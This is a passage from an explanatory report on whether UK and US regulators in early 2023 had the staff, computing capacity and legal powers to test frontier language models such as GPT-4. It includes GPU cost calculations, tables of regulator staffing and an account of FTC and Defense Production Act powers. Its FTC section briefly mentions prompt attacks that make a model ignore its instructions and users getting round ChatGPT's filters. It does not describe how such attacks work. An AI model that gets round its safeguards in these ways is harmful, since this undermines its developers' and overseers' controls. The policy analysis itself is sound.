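- **Vacancies:** The CMA had approved funding for five more data scientists. Filling those posts would have brought the total to 14, almost the 2019 figure.
- **Job titles:** The CMA advertised for data engineers in 2019 and had three by 2023. Some of the original 15 may have moved into engineering or technologist posts.
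- **Pay:** Hayter wrote that the CMA found it hard to attract and keep people with AI skills because it was competing with private companies.

Pay may also help to explain why Ofcom's AI team grew over roughly the same period. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said the team had grown from about 15 people to about 50 in five years. Ofcom could set its own salaries, while the CMA had to follow civil service pay rules, with some extra allowances for specialists. Dawes, who had spent 30 years in the civil service, said that Ofcom did not pay much more but that a little flexibility made a difference. Hayter told the same hearing that the CMA would need ten times its budget to match technology companies' salaries.

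Besides the difference in pay, Ofcom was recruiting for a large new job, regulating online safety, and Dawes thought people joined because they expected to achieve something there. The comparison suggests that a regulator could hire technical staff if it had a clear task and some freedom over pay.

### Ten people for four months

In May 2023 the CMA opened a review of foundation models. Between 15 and 20 people worked on it, which Hayter put at about 10 full-time equivalents over four months. That is about three and a third years of full-time work. Going by the hours the Financial Times reported, OpenAI's outside experts had spent at most about one year in total testing GPT-4. The CMA therefore put substantial staff time into AI at short notice, but used that time to study the market.

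The review covered competition between developers of foundation models, the models' effect on competition in other markets, and consumer protection. One worry was that a few companies might control the data, computing power and expertise needed to build the best models. Another was that a business using one developer's model might find it hard to switch to another developer's. A team can investigate these questions by studying contracts, prices and company plans, without sending a prompt to a model.

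The consumer side of the CMA's review came closer to testing. The CMA was concerned about false information, fake reviews and fraud that used AI, and a team could have measured how readily a chatbot produced each of them. Instead, the review led to proposed principles for companies, which the CMA published in September. This was reasonable for a competition authority. Hayter told MPs that the CMA was not part of the government's main AI Safety Summit that November because the summit was about frontier safety, while the CMA's job was competition and consumer protection.

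The CMA did not keep the review team as a permanent unit. It usually assembled lawyers, economists, policy staff and technologists for a project and then moved them to other cases. It had no dedicated staff for AI governance, although it said it was building longer-term expertise.

The House of Lords committee also asked the CMA about three types of algorithm audit. A governance audit examines a company's policies and records. An empirical audit gives the system inputs and measures its outputs, as a test of GPT-4 through an API would have done. A technical audit examines the code, the data or the model itself, which would have included studying GPT-4's weights.

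Hayter said the CMA had not audited a large language model in the previous five years, a period that includes all of early 2023. The CMA had completed about ten investigations of other large systems, which were comparable to governance and empirical audits. Hayter said it would be "well-equipped" to do technical audits too, but he gave no example of one. The CMA's previous work would have helped it plan a test of a chatbot's effects on consumers, but would have been much less useful for a test of hacking or weapons knowledge.

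### What ten UK regulators reported

The House of Lords committee put similar questions to ten regulators on 14 September 2023. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry's list of publications, shows that they all replied in October. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) compares their staff, in full-time equivalents. The main figures are:

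| Regulator | Data scientists | AI governance specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, including the Prudential Regulation Authority | 82 | 1.5 |
| Financial Conduct Authority | More than 75 | Not stated, but 3 staff in an AI lab |
| Ofcom (communications) | 60, including machine learning experts | 0, though related work used more than 20 staff |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 9, plus 3 data engineers and 20 technologists | 0 |
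| Advertising Standards Authority | 5 | 0 |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 3 | 0 |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 2 | 1.5 |
| Information Commissioner's Office (privacy) | Not stated | 9, with many more on "AI-related issues" |
| Ofqual (exams) | Not stated, but "a range of data experts" | 0 |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 |

The figures add up to at least 236 data scientists, and more than nine in ten of them worked at the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority or Ofcom. The regulators reported their own numbers and may have defined "data scientist" differently. The figures date from about four months after mid-June, so regulators that were growing probably had fewer data scientists in early 2023.

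It is hard to tell from a job title whether someone could test a language model. Most of the Bank's data scientists worked on monetary policy or in the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. An excellent statistician who analyses inflation data or a bank's accounts may never have used a language model's API. They could probably learn to run a public benchmark fairly quickly, but designing a new test for a dangerous capability would take them much longer.

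The table lists only 12 AI governance specialists, nine of them at the Information Commissioner's Office. That office had good reason to be interested in language models, because developers train them on text that includes personal information. Its specialists could ask whether a company had a legal basis for using the data and whether people could have false statements about themselves corrected. These questions have little to do with the dangers that Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test for.

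In the spring, regulators responded to ChatGPT mainly by writing guidance. In March, the medicines regulator published a post about language models as medical devices. In April, the Information Commissioner's Office published eight questions for developers and users of generative AI, and Ofcom wrote to broadcasters about deepfakes. This guidance was quick to produce and probably useful to companies, which mostly needed to know how existing rules applied.

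Small regulators would have struggled to do more. The medicines regulator, which might have had to judge a chatbot that sorted hospital patients by urgency, had two data scientists for all its work. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had none, although bias in language models was within its field. Its policy director, Anna Boaden, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the commission's budget had not risen for ten years, a real-terms cut of about 30%. The commission wanted to hire data scientists but had little money for it.

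### Why Ofcom's 60 data scientists were not a testing team

Ofcom looks like the best candidate in the table because it had a large technical staff and a direct interest in what people see online. In a September 2023 submission, Ofcom counted about 50 data science and machine learning experts among more than 100 technology experts. The Lords table gives 60, from a letter Ofcom sent on 5 October, but Dawes told MPs on 25 October that there were about 50. Since the lower figure came later, the difference probably reflects who Ofcom counted rather than hiring.

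Dawes also said that Ofcom had started five years earlier with a team of about 15 people "on large language models". That would have been around 2018, two years before GPT-3. Very few people specialised in large language models then, so she may have meant machine learning in general.

Ofcom's experts specialised in the industries it regulated. They worked on telecoms networks, satellites, broadcasting, content moderation and systems for checking users' ages. They used AI to transcribe broadcasts, analyse complaints and find out what affected broadband speeds. Ofcom had also built prototype tools for watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated material so that software can recognise it.

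Many of these skills would have been useful in testing a model. Someone who checks whether a filter catches terrorist videos knows how to assemble examples and count misses and false alarms. But they would need a specialist's help to judge a model's answer about a pathogen or a cyberattack.

By September 2023 Ofcom had recruited a few people with more relevant experience, who had built generative models for images and speech and evaluated machine learning systems for performance, bias and robustness. A team that included them could probably have repeated a good part of Stanford's HELM study. But Ofcom described them as recent recruits, so some may have arrived after early 2023. It also did not mention any experience of testing language models for dangerous capabilities.

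Ofcom did look into one severe risk, the use of generative AI to write malicious software. It talked to the companies it regulated about how they used the technology, and took part in international standards bodies. This could help telecoms companies protect their networks, but it would not have shown Ofcom how good GPT-4 was at hacking.

Ofcom's method also directed its experts away from examining models first. Dawes explained that Ofcom regulates services, not technologies, and starts with the harm that reaches the public. If a chatbot on a social network encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves, Ofcom's experts would start with the conversations and work back to the algorithm and its training data. This approach focuses a limited staff on problems people actually have.

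The Labour MP Dawn Butler objected that a regulator working this way might not see a harm until it was too late. Dawes replied that Parliament had set out which harms Ofcom should address, that Ofcom had researched them, and that it would have to keep adapting as they changed. She had already told another MP that companies would have to assess the risks of major changes such as a new chatbot. Working back from complaints works well for familiar harms like self-harm content. Butler's objection is stronger for an ability nobody has used yet, such as help with a biological weapon, because there would be no complaints to start from.

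Ofcom could perhaps have spared ten people to test language models in early 2023. It had about 1,350 staff by October, but around 350 of them worked on online safety, and it was preparing for a law that Parliament was about to pass. Ministers had not asked it to assess frontier models, and its chief executive would have had to justify delaying online safety work to move ten scarce specialists to testing them.

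### Did the regulators think they were ready?

Most of the regulators who gave evidence to Parliament in autumn 2023 were fairly confident in their technical capacity. When MPs asked whether Ofcom was equipped to regulate AI, Dawes said "the short answer is yes", and called its technical staff "enough for now". Her colleague Yih-Choung Teh told the Lords that Ofcom was in "a pretty good place". Hayley Fletcher of the CMA said it had significant internal capability, and Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office said its mission helped it attract strong candidates. The exception was Boaden, who called technical capacity one of her commission's biggest challenges.

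These witnesses had some reason to sound confident, since the government had just decided to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new one. They were also answering a narrower question than whether they could test GPT-4. Dawes mainly argued that Ofcom's laws applied whatever technology a company used. That is a good reason to think Ofcom could act against a harmful chatbot on a service it regulated, but it is little evidence that its staff could measure the underlying model's capabilities.

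The Lords committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, told Fletcher that her answers seemed more optimistic than the CMA's letter, which had described legal limits on its ability to test companies' algorithms. Fletcher accepted that there were some limitations but said the CMA had so far had the tools it needed.

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported that a lack of expertise for technical audits was "a recurring theme across regulators", though it thought Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office were relatively well resourced. It asked the government to give the main regulators standard powers to audit AI. Its finding on expertise conflicts with the CMA's claim to be well equipped. The committee's view is more convincing because it had compared ten regulators and was not judging its own staff, while the CMA could not point to any audit of a language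 model. But the committee did not test anyone's skills, and the only evidence it cited directly for this passage came from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, one of the smaller bodies.

More staff would not have solved the whole problem. The Royal Academy of Engineering told the committee that no regulator was directly responsible for issues such as accuracy and bias, which affect language models in every industry. The committee also heard that having each regulator evaluate every model would be impractical. If a bank, a hospital and a broadcaster all used GPT-4, three regulators could spend months repeating the same tests, and each would still lack weapons specialists.

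Four of the regulators could already share the work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the CMA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority. The forum had a central staff of about 18 and was studying how to audit algorithms. The CMA, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority had more than 140 data scientists between them, and the Information Commissioner's Office gave no figure. A joint team of ten could have started with public benchmarks while it looked for outside experts. In September 2023 the government gave the forum £2 million for a joint AI project, but the project was a service to advise companies on regulation.

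## How much computing power could the two governments use?

If the UK's regulators had assigned ten data scientists to language models, the team would not have needed many computers, because testing a finished model takes tens of thousands of times less computing than training one. By early 2023 both countries had large enough public machines, but they had built them for science. Anyone who wanted to test a model had to compete with physicists and climate modellers for time, or rent chips from a cloud company.

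### Running a model and training one

GPT-3 makes a good example because OpenAI published its size, 175 billion parameters, which it did not do for GPT-4. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, the weights fill:

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 GB

A standard server with eight 80 GB A100s has 640 GB of memory, so the model fits and leaves 290 GB for the text it is processing.

The time needed depends on the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion of these a second at 16-bit precision, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose it reaches 30% of that peak, or 93.6 trillion a second. A test of 10 million tokens, enough for 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each, would then take:

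2 × 175 billion × 10 million = 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP

3.5 × 10^18 ÷ (9.36 × 10^13 per second) ≈ 37,400 seconds ≈ 10 GPU-hours

Eight A100s would finish in less than an hour and a half.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the program also has to work out how to adjust every weight. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these numbers gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, very close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23. On 1,000 A100s, again at 30% of peak speed, the training would take:

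3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (1,000 × 9.36 × 10^13 per second) ≈ 3.35 million seconds ≈ 39 days

That is about 930,000 GPU-hours, or 90,000 times as much as the test.

The 30% is the weakest assumption. It is reasonable for training and for answering many prompts at once, but too high for a single conversation, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips have to read all 350 GB of weights from memory for each one. Eight A100s can read about 16,000 GB a second, so writing 10 million tokens one after another would take about 61 hours, or nearly 490 GPU-hours. Even at this speed, renting the chips at $1 to $4 per GPU-hour would cost only about $500 to $2,000.

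The two governments could also have run much larger tests. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million would take about three million answers. At 500 tokens each, those answers would need about 1,600 GPU-hours, or just over a week on eight A100s. Stanford's HELM tests of OPT-175B used less than half a percent of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

Fine-tuning takes more memory but not much more time. A common method, which adjusts all the weights, needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for a model of this size. That fills at least 35 A100s, so a team would need five servers. Training on 10 million tokens would take about 31 GPU-hours. Methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones can fit on a single server.

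### The UK's 984 A100s

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, published in March 2023, gives the best account of the UK's public machines. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led the panel that wrote it. The panel found that researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 A100s, and its figures for individual sites add up to 984.

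| System | GPUs | How busy it was |
|---|---|---|
| Tursa, part of DiRAC | 456 A100s | DiRAC as a whole was 120% oversubscribed |
| Wilkes3, part of CSD3 | 320 A100s | CSD3 had no time left for the next six months |
| Baskerville | 208 A100s | 82% in use on average in 2022, with a peak of 96% |
| JADE | 504 V100s, an older Nvidia chip | At its target of 80% of academic time |
| ARCHER2 | None in its main system | 88% in use on average since its launch |

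A system that is 80% busy is nearly full, because the jobs waiting to run rarely fit exactly into the free space. The people who ran these systems reported the figures and had an interest in showing that they needed more equipment, but one project supports their figures. Researchers at Imperial College London and DeepMind needed 850,000 GPU-hours for a chemistry project, which would have taken all 984 A100s for 36 days. They used a German supercomputer instead.

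The panel also put the UK's share of the world's computing capacity at 1.3% in November 2022. This figure comes from the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by their speed at solving a standard set of equations. The list omits machines whose owners do not enter them, and speed on this test is a poor guide to performance on AI. For example, ARCHER2, the UK's most powerful public supercomputer, ranked 28th although its main system had no GPUs. For testing a language model, the count of 984 A100s is much more informative than the 1.3%.

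Nobody had reserved any of these A100s for government testing. Academics applied for time on the national systems, and reviewers judged whether each project was feasible and scientifically valuable. The panel observed that this favoured "excellent science rather than mission-led activity". A civil servant's application to check a chatbot for dangerous knowledge would have been weak, even if the answer was useful to ministers. The government also owned some large machines, but the Met Office needed its system for weather forecasts and the Atomic Weapons Establishment needed its own to simulate nuclear weapons. Both gave outsiders little or no access.

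A department could have avoided the queue by renting cloud chips. The environment department already used Microsoft's cloud to train image-recognition models to find old drainage channels in peat bogs. At $1 to $4 per GPU-hour, a server of eight A100s would have cost about $6,000 to $23,000 for a month. This would have been a minor expense for a department testing one model at a time, although it might have had to wait for chips as demand grew in 2023. Some academics told the panel that cloud prices were prohibitive, but they had small grants and often wanted many chips at once.

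The panel asked the government to set up an AI Research Resource by summer 2023, with at least 3,000 of the best available chips. It wanted companies to be able to use the resource to share their models securely with selected users, which would have made the resource much more useful for evaluation. The government did not have it running by mid-June 2023. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, the resource now has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel GPUs in Cambridge. The trade association techUK says the government's newer plan for dividing up computing time includes an allocation for the AI Security Institute.

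### Perlmutter, Summit and Frontier

Three of the US Energy Department's public supercomputers, Perlmutter, Summit and Frontier, had about 71,000 GPUs between them. Perlmutter is at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose computing centre, NERSC, lists 1,536 nodes (individual servers) with four A100s each. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2023 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2024) describes Summit and Frontier, both then at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

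| Machine | GPUs | Memory per GPU | Nodes needed to hold a 350 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter | 6,144 Nvidia A100s | 40 GB | 3 |
| Summit | 27,648 Nvidia V100s | 16 GB | 4 |
| Frontier | 37,632 AMD MI250Xs | 128 GB | 1 |

Frontier opened for full production on 5 April 2023. Each of its 9,408 nodes could hold a model the size of GPT-3, but researchers had written much of their AI software for Nvidia chips and would have had to adapt it for Frontier's AMD chips.

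As in the UK, these machines were for science. NERSC divided 7.4 million GPU node-hours on Perlmutter for 2023 among the Energy Department's research programmes, including 1.2 million for materials science and 218,000 for computing research. Projects had to support the mission of the department's Office of Science, and researchers with other funding had to explain how their work fitted that mission. The main deadline for requests was 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, though the centre accepted late ones. By 2025, the Office of Science's programme managers were allocating 80% of the time, with 10% awarded through a competition and 10% allocated by the centre itself, according to *NERSC Overview* (Deslippe, 2025).

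Even the small share for computing research was far more than a test needed. With four GPUs in each node, its 218,000 node-hours equaled 872,000 GPU-hours, almost enough to train GPT-3 and enough to run the 10-million-token test more than 80,000 times.

Oak Ridge planned to give 60% of its computing time to INCITE, a yearly contest for very large scientific projects, and a second contest received 20%. Government agencies could enter INCITE, according to R&D World, but competition was stiff. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* reports that 108 teams asked for more than 103.5 million node-hours for 2024. An agency that became interested in language models after ChatGPT's release would probably have missed the INCITE round for 2023.

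The laboratory controlled the last 20%, though it set aside up to half of that for a programme to prepare software for the new machines. This discretionary time was the quickest way to get access. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility accepted requests for it all year and typically granted about 20,000 node-hours. The average award on Frontier in 2023 was nearly 25,000 node-hours, or about 100,000 GPU-hours, roughly five times what HELM used for all the models it ran itself.

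No agency seems to have asked for this time to test a commercial language model. Abraham and colleagues list the discretionary projects for 2023, and NIST had only one, on modelling forest fuels. Several other teams built language models, for example to read health records, but none of the titles mentions testing a product like GPT-4. Titles can leave out a lot, and one project on Frontier, led from the University of Montreal, was called only "Large-Scale AI Models". Still, if an agency had a serious testing programme, some sign of it would probably appear in a list this long.

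Summit also had a protected section for health records and information covered by arms export rules. A team could have used that section to test LLaMA on some sensitive questions, though not classified ones.

Some signs suggest that computing time was easier to get in the US than in the UK. INCITE teams used less of Frontier than planned for much of 2023 because they were still getting used to it, although other projects used some of the spare time. In September, NERSC charged half price for Perlmutter's GPUs to spread demand over the year, according to TechRadar's *Scientists can get massive discounts when renting Nvidia's A100 GPUs*. The Energy Department could have given some of this time to its TrojAI testers at Sandia, but apparently it had not been instructed to.

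### The plan for a US research resource

Academics without links to the Energy Department had much less access, and Congress had asked for a plan to help them. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (January 2023) proposed a National AI Research Resource. Students, universities, non-profits and small companies would share computers, data and training through one website. At least one of the computers would be able to train models with a trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3.

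The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would pay for the computers and other resources, with $750 million invested every two years to keep them up to date. The task force listed AI auditing, testing and safety among the fields that would benefit. Many of the specialists that governments lacked could therefore have trained on the resource, and outside auditors could have used it for their work.

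But Congress had to authorise and fund the resource, so no agency could use it in early 2023. The task force also suggested a pilot that could start sooner. A House bill in the US Congress that began in January 2025 still cited the task force's recommendation to create the resource.

### The developers' clusters

The developers had far more computing power than the UK. According to the UK government's review, OpenAI used 10,000 GPUs on Microsoft's cloud in 2020, and Meta used 21,400 A100s in 2022. Meta had nearly 22 times as many A100s as all British researchers combined. On the assumptions above, it could have trained GPT-3 in less than two days.

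The US government's machines look much closer to the developers' by number of GPUs, since Frontier alone had more than Meta's 21,400. But a company could give thousands of chips to one model for months, while Frontier's managers had to divide its time among many scientific projects.

OpenAI has never published how much computing it used to train GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 60 times as much as GPT-3. Outsiders had to infer this from incomplete information, so the true figure could be quite different. If it is about right, and the chips again ran at 30% of their peak speed, the training would have taken:

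- about seven years on the UK's 984 A100s;
- about 13 months on Perlmutter;
- a little over three months on 25,000 A100s;
- about eight weeks on the whole of Frontier, using AMD's peak figure of 383 trillion operations a second for each GPU.

The last of these would have been difficult in practice. The US government would have had to stop all other work on Frontier during the machine's first months of production, and its engineers would have had to make new software run reliably on nearly 38,000 chips. The government would also have needed the data and expertise that OpenAI had spent years acquiring.

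### Which tests were out of reach?

A shortage of computing power ruled out very few tests of already trained models. It mainly limited what the governments could learn by training their own models.

| Task | Computing needed | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking or red teaming GPT-4 through its API | No GPUs of the tester's own | Possible | Possible |
| Running a 175-billion-parameter model | 8 A100s | Possible | Possible |
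| Fine-tuning all of that model's weights | 40 A100s | Possible, with priority or rented chips | Possible |
| Training GPT-3 from scratch | 1,000 A100s for 39 days | Only by taking over every public A100 | Possible with a very large award |
| Training a model like GPT-4 | 25,000 A100s for about three months | Not possible | Only by taking over most or all of Frontier for months |

These figures are for computing alone and leave out the access and staff that a team would also have needed.

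The conclusion also holds for a model much larger than GPT-3. If OpenAI had given a government the weights of GPT-4, and they were ten times as large as GPT-3's, they would have filled 3.5 terabytes. A team would have needed 44 A100s with 80 GB each, or six servers, to hold them. Tursa had more than ten times that many GPUs, although the team would have needed more than 44 of them because each had less memory. The UK could have found that much computing in an emergency, but it would still have needed OpenAI to provide the weights.

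Some tests become expensive when a team has to repeat them. If an agent works on a task for hours and rereads its history before each step, a single attempt can use millions of tokens. A thousand attempts at 10 million tokens each would take about 10,000 GPU-hours on the 30% assumption, or around 50 days on eight A100s. This would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which is a lot for a university group but little for a national government.

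### Does safety research need larger machines?

The calculation above covers testing, but some safety research also requires training models. For example, to find out whether leaving papers on toxins out of the training data would stop a model from learning how to make toxins, researchers have to train one model with the papers and another without, then compare the two. To find out whether the result changes with model size, they have to repeat this at several sizes. In 2022, Anthropic was able to study how model size affected red teaming because it had built its own models at three sizes.

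Some British researchers relied on companies or foreign partners for their computing, and the UK government's review panel thought this was bad for oversight and safety as well as for the researchers' freedom to choose projects. The review also reported Anthropic's suggestion that the US public sector would need about 100,000 of the best GPUs, equivalent to about 16 Perlmutters, to be truly competitive with private laboratories. But competing with the companies is much more demanding than checking their models, and a government could check the models without trying to compete.

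The Alan Turing Institute wanted the UK to build large language models itself. Its proposed Turing Foundation Model would have been a "sovereign" resource for the public sector, developed with government bodies and private companies. The project would also have trained hundreds of PhD students, who might have been its most valuable contribution to evaluation, because people who have built a large model know where its faults tend to come from and few British officials had that experience. Researchers could also have examined everything that went into the model, including the training data. In March 2023, however, the institute was still developing the plan.

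A public body could train a model of GPT-3's size if it made this a priority. Researchers trained BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on 384 A100s in a French public supercomputer over four months. The UK could have matched that with about two-fifths of its public A100s, but this would have taken the chips away from scientists already using them. The 3,000 chips that the panel recommended could have trained GPT-3 in about 13 days, but GPT-4 would have taken more than two years, by Epoch AI's estimate.

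Many experiments can use a much smaller model. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 360 GPU-hours. Eight A100s could do it in two days, so a small team could train dozens of versions in a few months, changing one thing each time. However, small models may not have the abilities that worry governments, and a method that removes a fault from a small model may fail on a large one. Small-scale research can show which ideas are worth trying at full scale, but trying them still requires a large cluster.

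In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) supported a national computing resource and recommended that it offer API access to frontier models alongside its own chips. They pointed out that the resource was partly meant to let academics scrutinise the world's most advanced models, and they thought the government could achieve this more directly by helping academics use models that companies had already trained. One of the five authors worked at OpenAI, which might have preferred outside users to a publicly funded competitor, but the difference in time supports their argument. The UK would have needed years on its existing machines to build something like GPT-4, while OpenAI could have opened an account for a research team in minutes.

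## Could either government compel a developer to give access?

OpenAI could have opened an account for a government team in minutes, but no law in the US or the UK clearly required it to. In early 2023 both governments could order companies to produce documents and answer questions, under laws written for other purposes. Neither is known to have used these powers by mid-June to find out what a frontier model could do, and neither had a proven way to test a model against its developer's wishes.

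A government that wants to learn about a model might demand four different things:

- documents that already exist, such as internal reports on the red teaming of GPT-4;
- written answers to questions, such as how many prompts the weapons specialists tried;
- test results, which may be old ones in the company's files or new ones from a test that the government has chosen;
- the model itself, through an account or as a copy of the weights.

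Documents, answers and old test results depend on what the company thought to look for. If nobody at OpenAI had asked GPT-4 about a particular toxin, the company's files would not show what information the model could provide about it. New tests or direct access would have let officials choose the questions themselves.

The table shows how far the main powers of early 2023 went.

| Power | Documents | Written answers | Test results | The model |
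|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC special reports (section 6(b)) | Mainly through the report | Yes | Old ones | No clear power |
| FTC civil investigative demands | Yes | Yes | Old ones | Arguable |
| US Defense Production Act (section 705) | Yes | Yes | Old ones | Arguable |
| CMA, in a formal study or case | Yes | Yes | Old ones | No |
| UK Information Commissioner's notices | Yes, on personal data | Yes, on personal data | Old ones, on personal data | Partly |

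### The FTC's orders and demands

In 1914, Congress gave the FTC the power to order reports from companies. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require a company to file a special report, or to answer specific questions in writing, about its business, conduct and practices (Federal Trade Commission, 2025). The agency can do this without alleging wrongdoing, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI.

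The Federal Trade Commission could therefore have written to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in December 2022, asked each how it tested for dangerous abilities, and compared the replies. It later sent companies a similar order about AI companion chatbots, asking how they monitored for negative effects before and after release.

A civil investigative demand is closer to a subpoena. Under the U.S. Code, the FTC can issue one to anyone it has reason to believe holds documents, "tangible things" or information relevant to unfair or deceptive business practices. The recipient may have to produce documents, answer questions in writing or testify.

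The FTC sent such a demand to OpenAI in July 2023, about a month after the UK named its taskforce chair. The Washington Post published a leaked copy on 13 July. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) describes a 20-page demand for records on how the company handled the risks of its models. CIO Dive counted 49 requests in it, most with several parts, including one for a detailed account of the data used to develop every large language model since mid-2020.

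The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* describes the rest of the demand. The FTC wanted copies of OpenAI's advertisements, to see what the company told customers about accuracy. It asked how OpenAI handled false statements about real people. It also asked about a bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations, and about attacks in which someone tricks a model into ignoring its instructions.

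The FTC asked for complaints about specific "safety challenges" caused by OpenAI's models. Under that heading, the GPT-4 system card lists weapons proliferation and cybersecurity, which were among the dangers that most concerned governments. But a person who got useful advice about a weapon would have had no reason to complain, so the FTC could have learned much more from the replies about how OpenAI handled problems that users reported than about what GPT-4 could do.

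It is uncertain whether the FTC could have demanded GPT-4 itself. The Code of Federal Regulations treats electronically stored information as a kind of document, and a model's weights are stored electronically. The FTC could have argued that it needed the weights to find out whether OpenAI had misled or endangered its customers. OpenAI would surely have replied that copying its most valuable asset went far beyond what such an inquiry required. No court seems to have settled the question, and the accounts of the 49 requests don't mention one for the model.

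Even a demand for ordinary documents can take time to enforce. A company may ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the full Commission decides. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to federal court. The U.S. Code also forbids the FTC to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, though it may pass them to law enforcement agencies. So the FTC could have learned about GPT-4 from an investigation without telling the public, or perhaps even officials elsewhere in government who were writing AI policy.

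Senator Ted Cruz thought even the demand for records went too far. In a letter of 11 September 2023, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), he objected that Congress had never explicitly authorised the FTC to police AI. The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Seeks Answers on FTC’s Lawless Attempt at Regulating AI*, adds that Congress had not told the agency to pursue disinformation or "harms of representation", and criticises the FTC for wanting OpenAI to report on users who had got round ChatGPT's filters.

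His objection is stronger for some of the requests than for others. The FTC had brought many cases over careless data security and false advertising, and it did not need a special AI law to ask OpenAI about either. But the FTC had little experience with weapons, and the Institute for Law & AI cites commentators who thought consumer protection law would be an "awkward tool" for such risks. The memo suggests an indirect route to testing. Most of the FTC's data security cases ended in settlements in which companies agreed to third-party audits. A settlement with an AI developer could have required outside tests of its models, but only after an investigation that might last years.

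### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The US president had a broader power under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information and reports from "any person", take sworn testimony, and inspect their records, "premises or property". The information must be necessary or appropriate for carrying out the act. The government must first define the purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no agency already has adequate data.

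Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine would be trivial for a large company, but its executives would presumably take the prison term more seriously. A court can also order compliance and punish a refusal as contempt.

The Commerce Department already held this power in early 2023 under an earlier executive order. Its Bureau of Industry and Security mostly used it to survey industries important to defence. The bureau finished a study of supply chains for communications technology in February 2022. The bureau had last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

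President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 turned section 705 into a continuing duty to report. The White House gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models with possible military uses. Companies had to report on:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it;
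- who owned and held the weights of such models, and how they secured them;
- the results of red teaming, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Until NIST wrote its guidance on red teaming, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software flaws and attacks, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. OpenAI's outside experts and the Alignment Research Center had covered similar subjects for GPT-4. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

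Companies did not have to give the government the model, but it is less clear whether they had to run new tests. The executive order mentions only reporting results "based on guidance developed by NIST". *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024) quotes a letter from twenty state attorneys general, who read the order as requiring companies to conduct tests as well. Either way, company staff would have done the testing and officials would have read the reports.

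The duty would also probably have missed GPT-4. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the general threshold. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, and an A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14:

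10^20 ÷ (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 320,000 A100s

That is about 15 times as many as Meta used in 2022, so the order was aimed mainly at the next generation of models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the general threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use".

The department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, only 88 days after the order. It then proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The rule would have required companies to tell the department each quarter about large training runs planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take about 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, the work of two or three full-time employees.

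### Did the order stretch the act?

Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist then at a non-profit that promotes new technology, made three arguments against the reporting duty to a House subcommittee in March 2024. First, the Defense Production Act exists to increase production in emergencies, but the order used it to impose ongoing paperwork on companies that might not sell to the government. Second, Congress makes the laws and was already considering dozens of AI bills, so the president could not regulate the industry through a general reference to an old statute. Third, rapid progress in AI was not an emergency, especially as American companies were leading it.

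Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, called the order "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. She pointed out that AI was not going to go away, so the new powers had no natural end.

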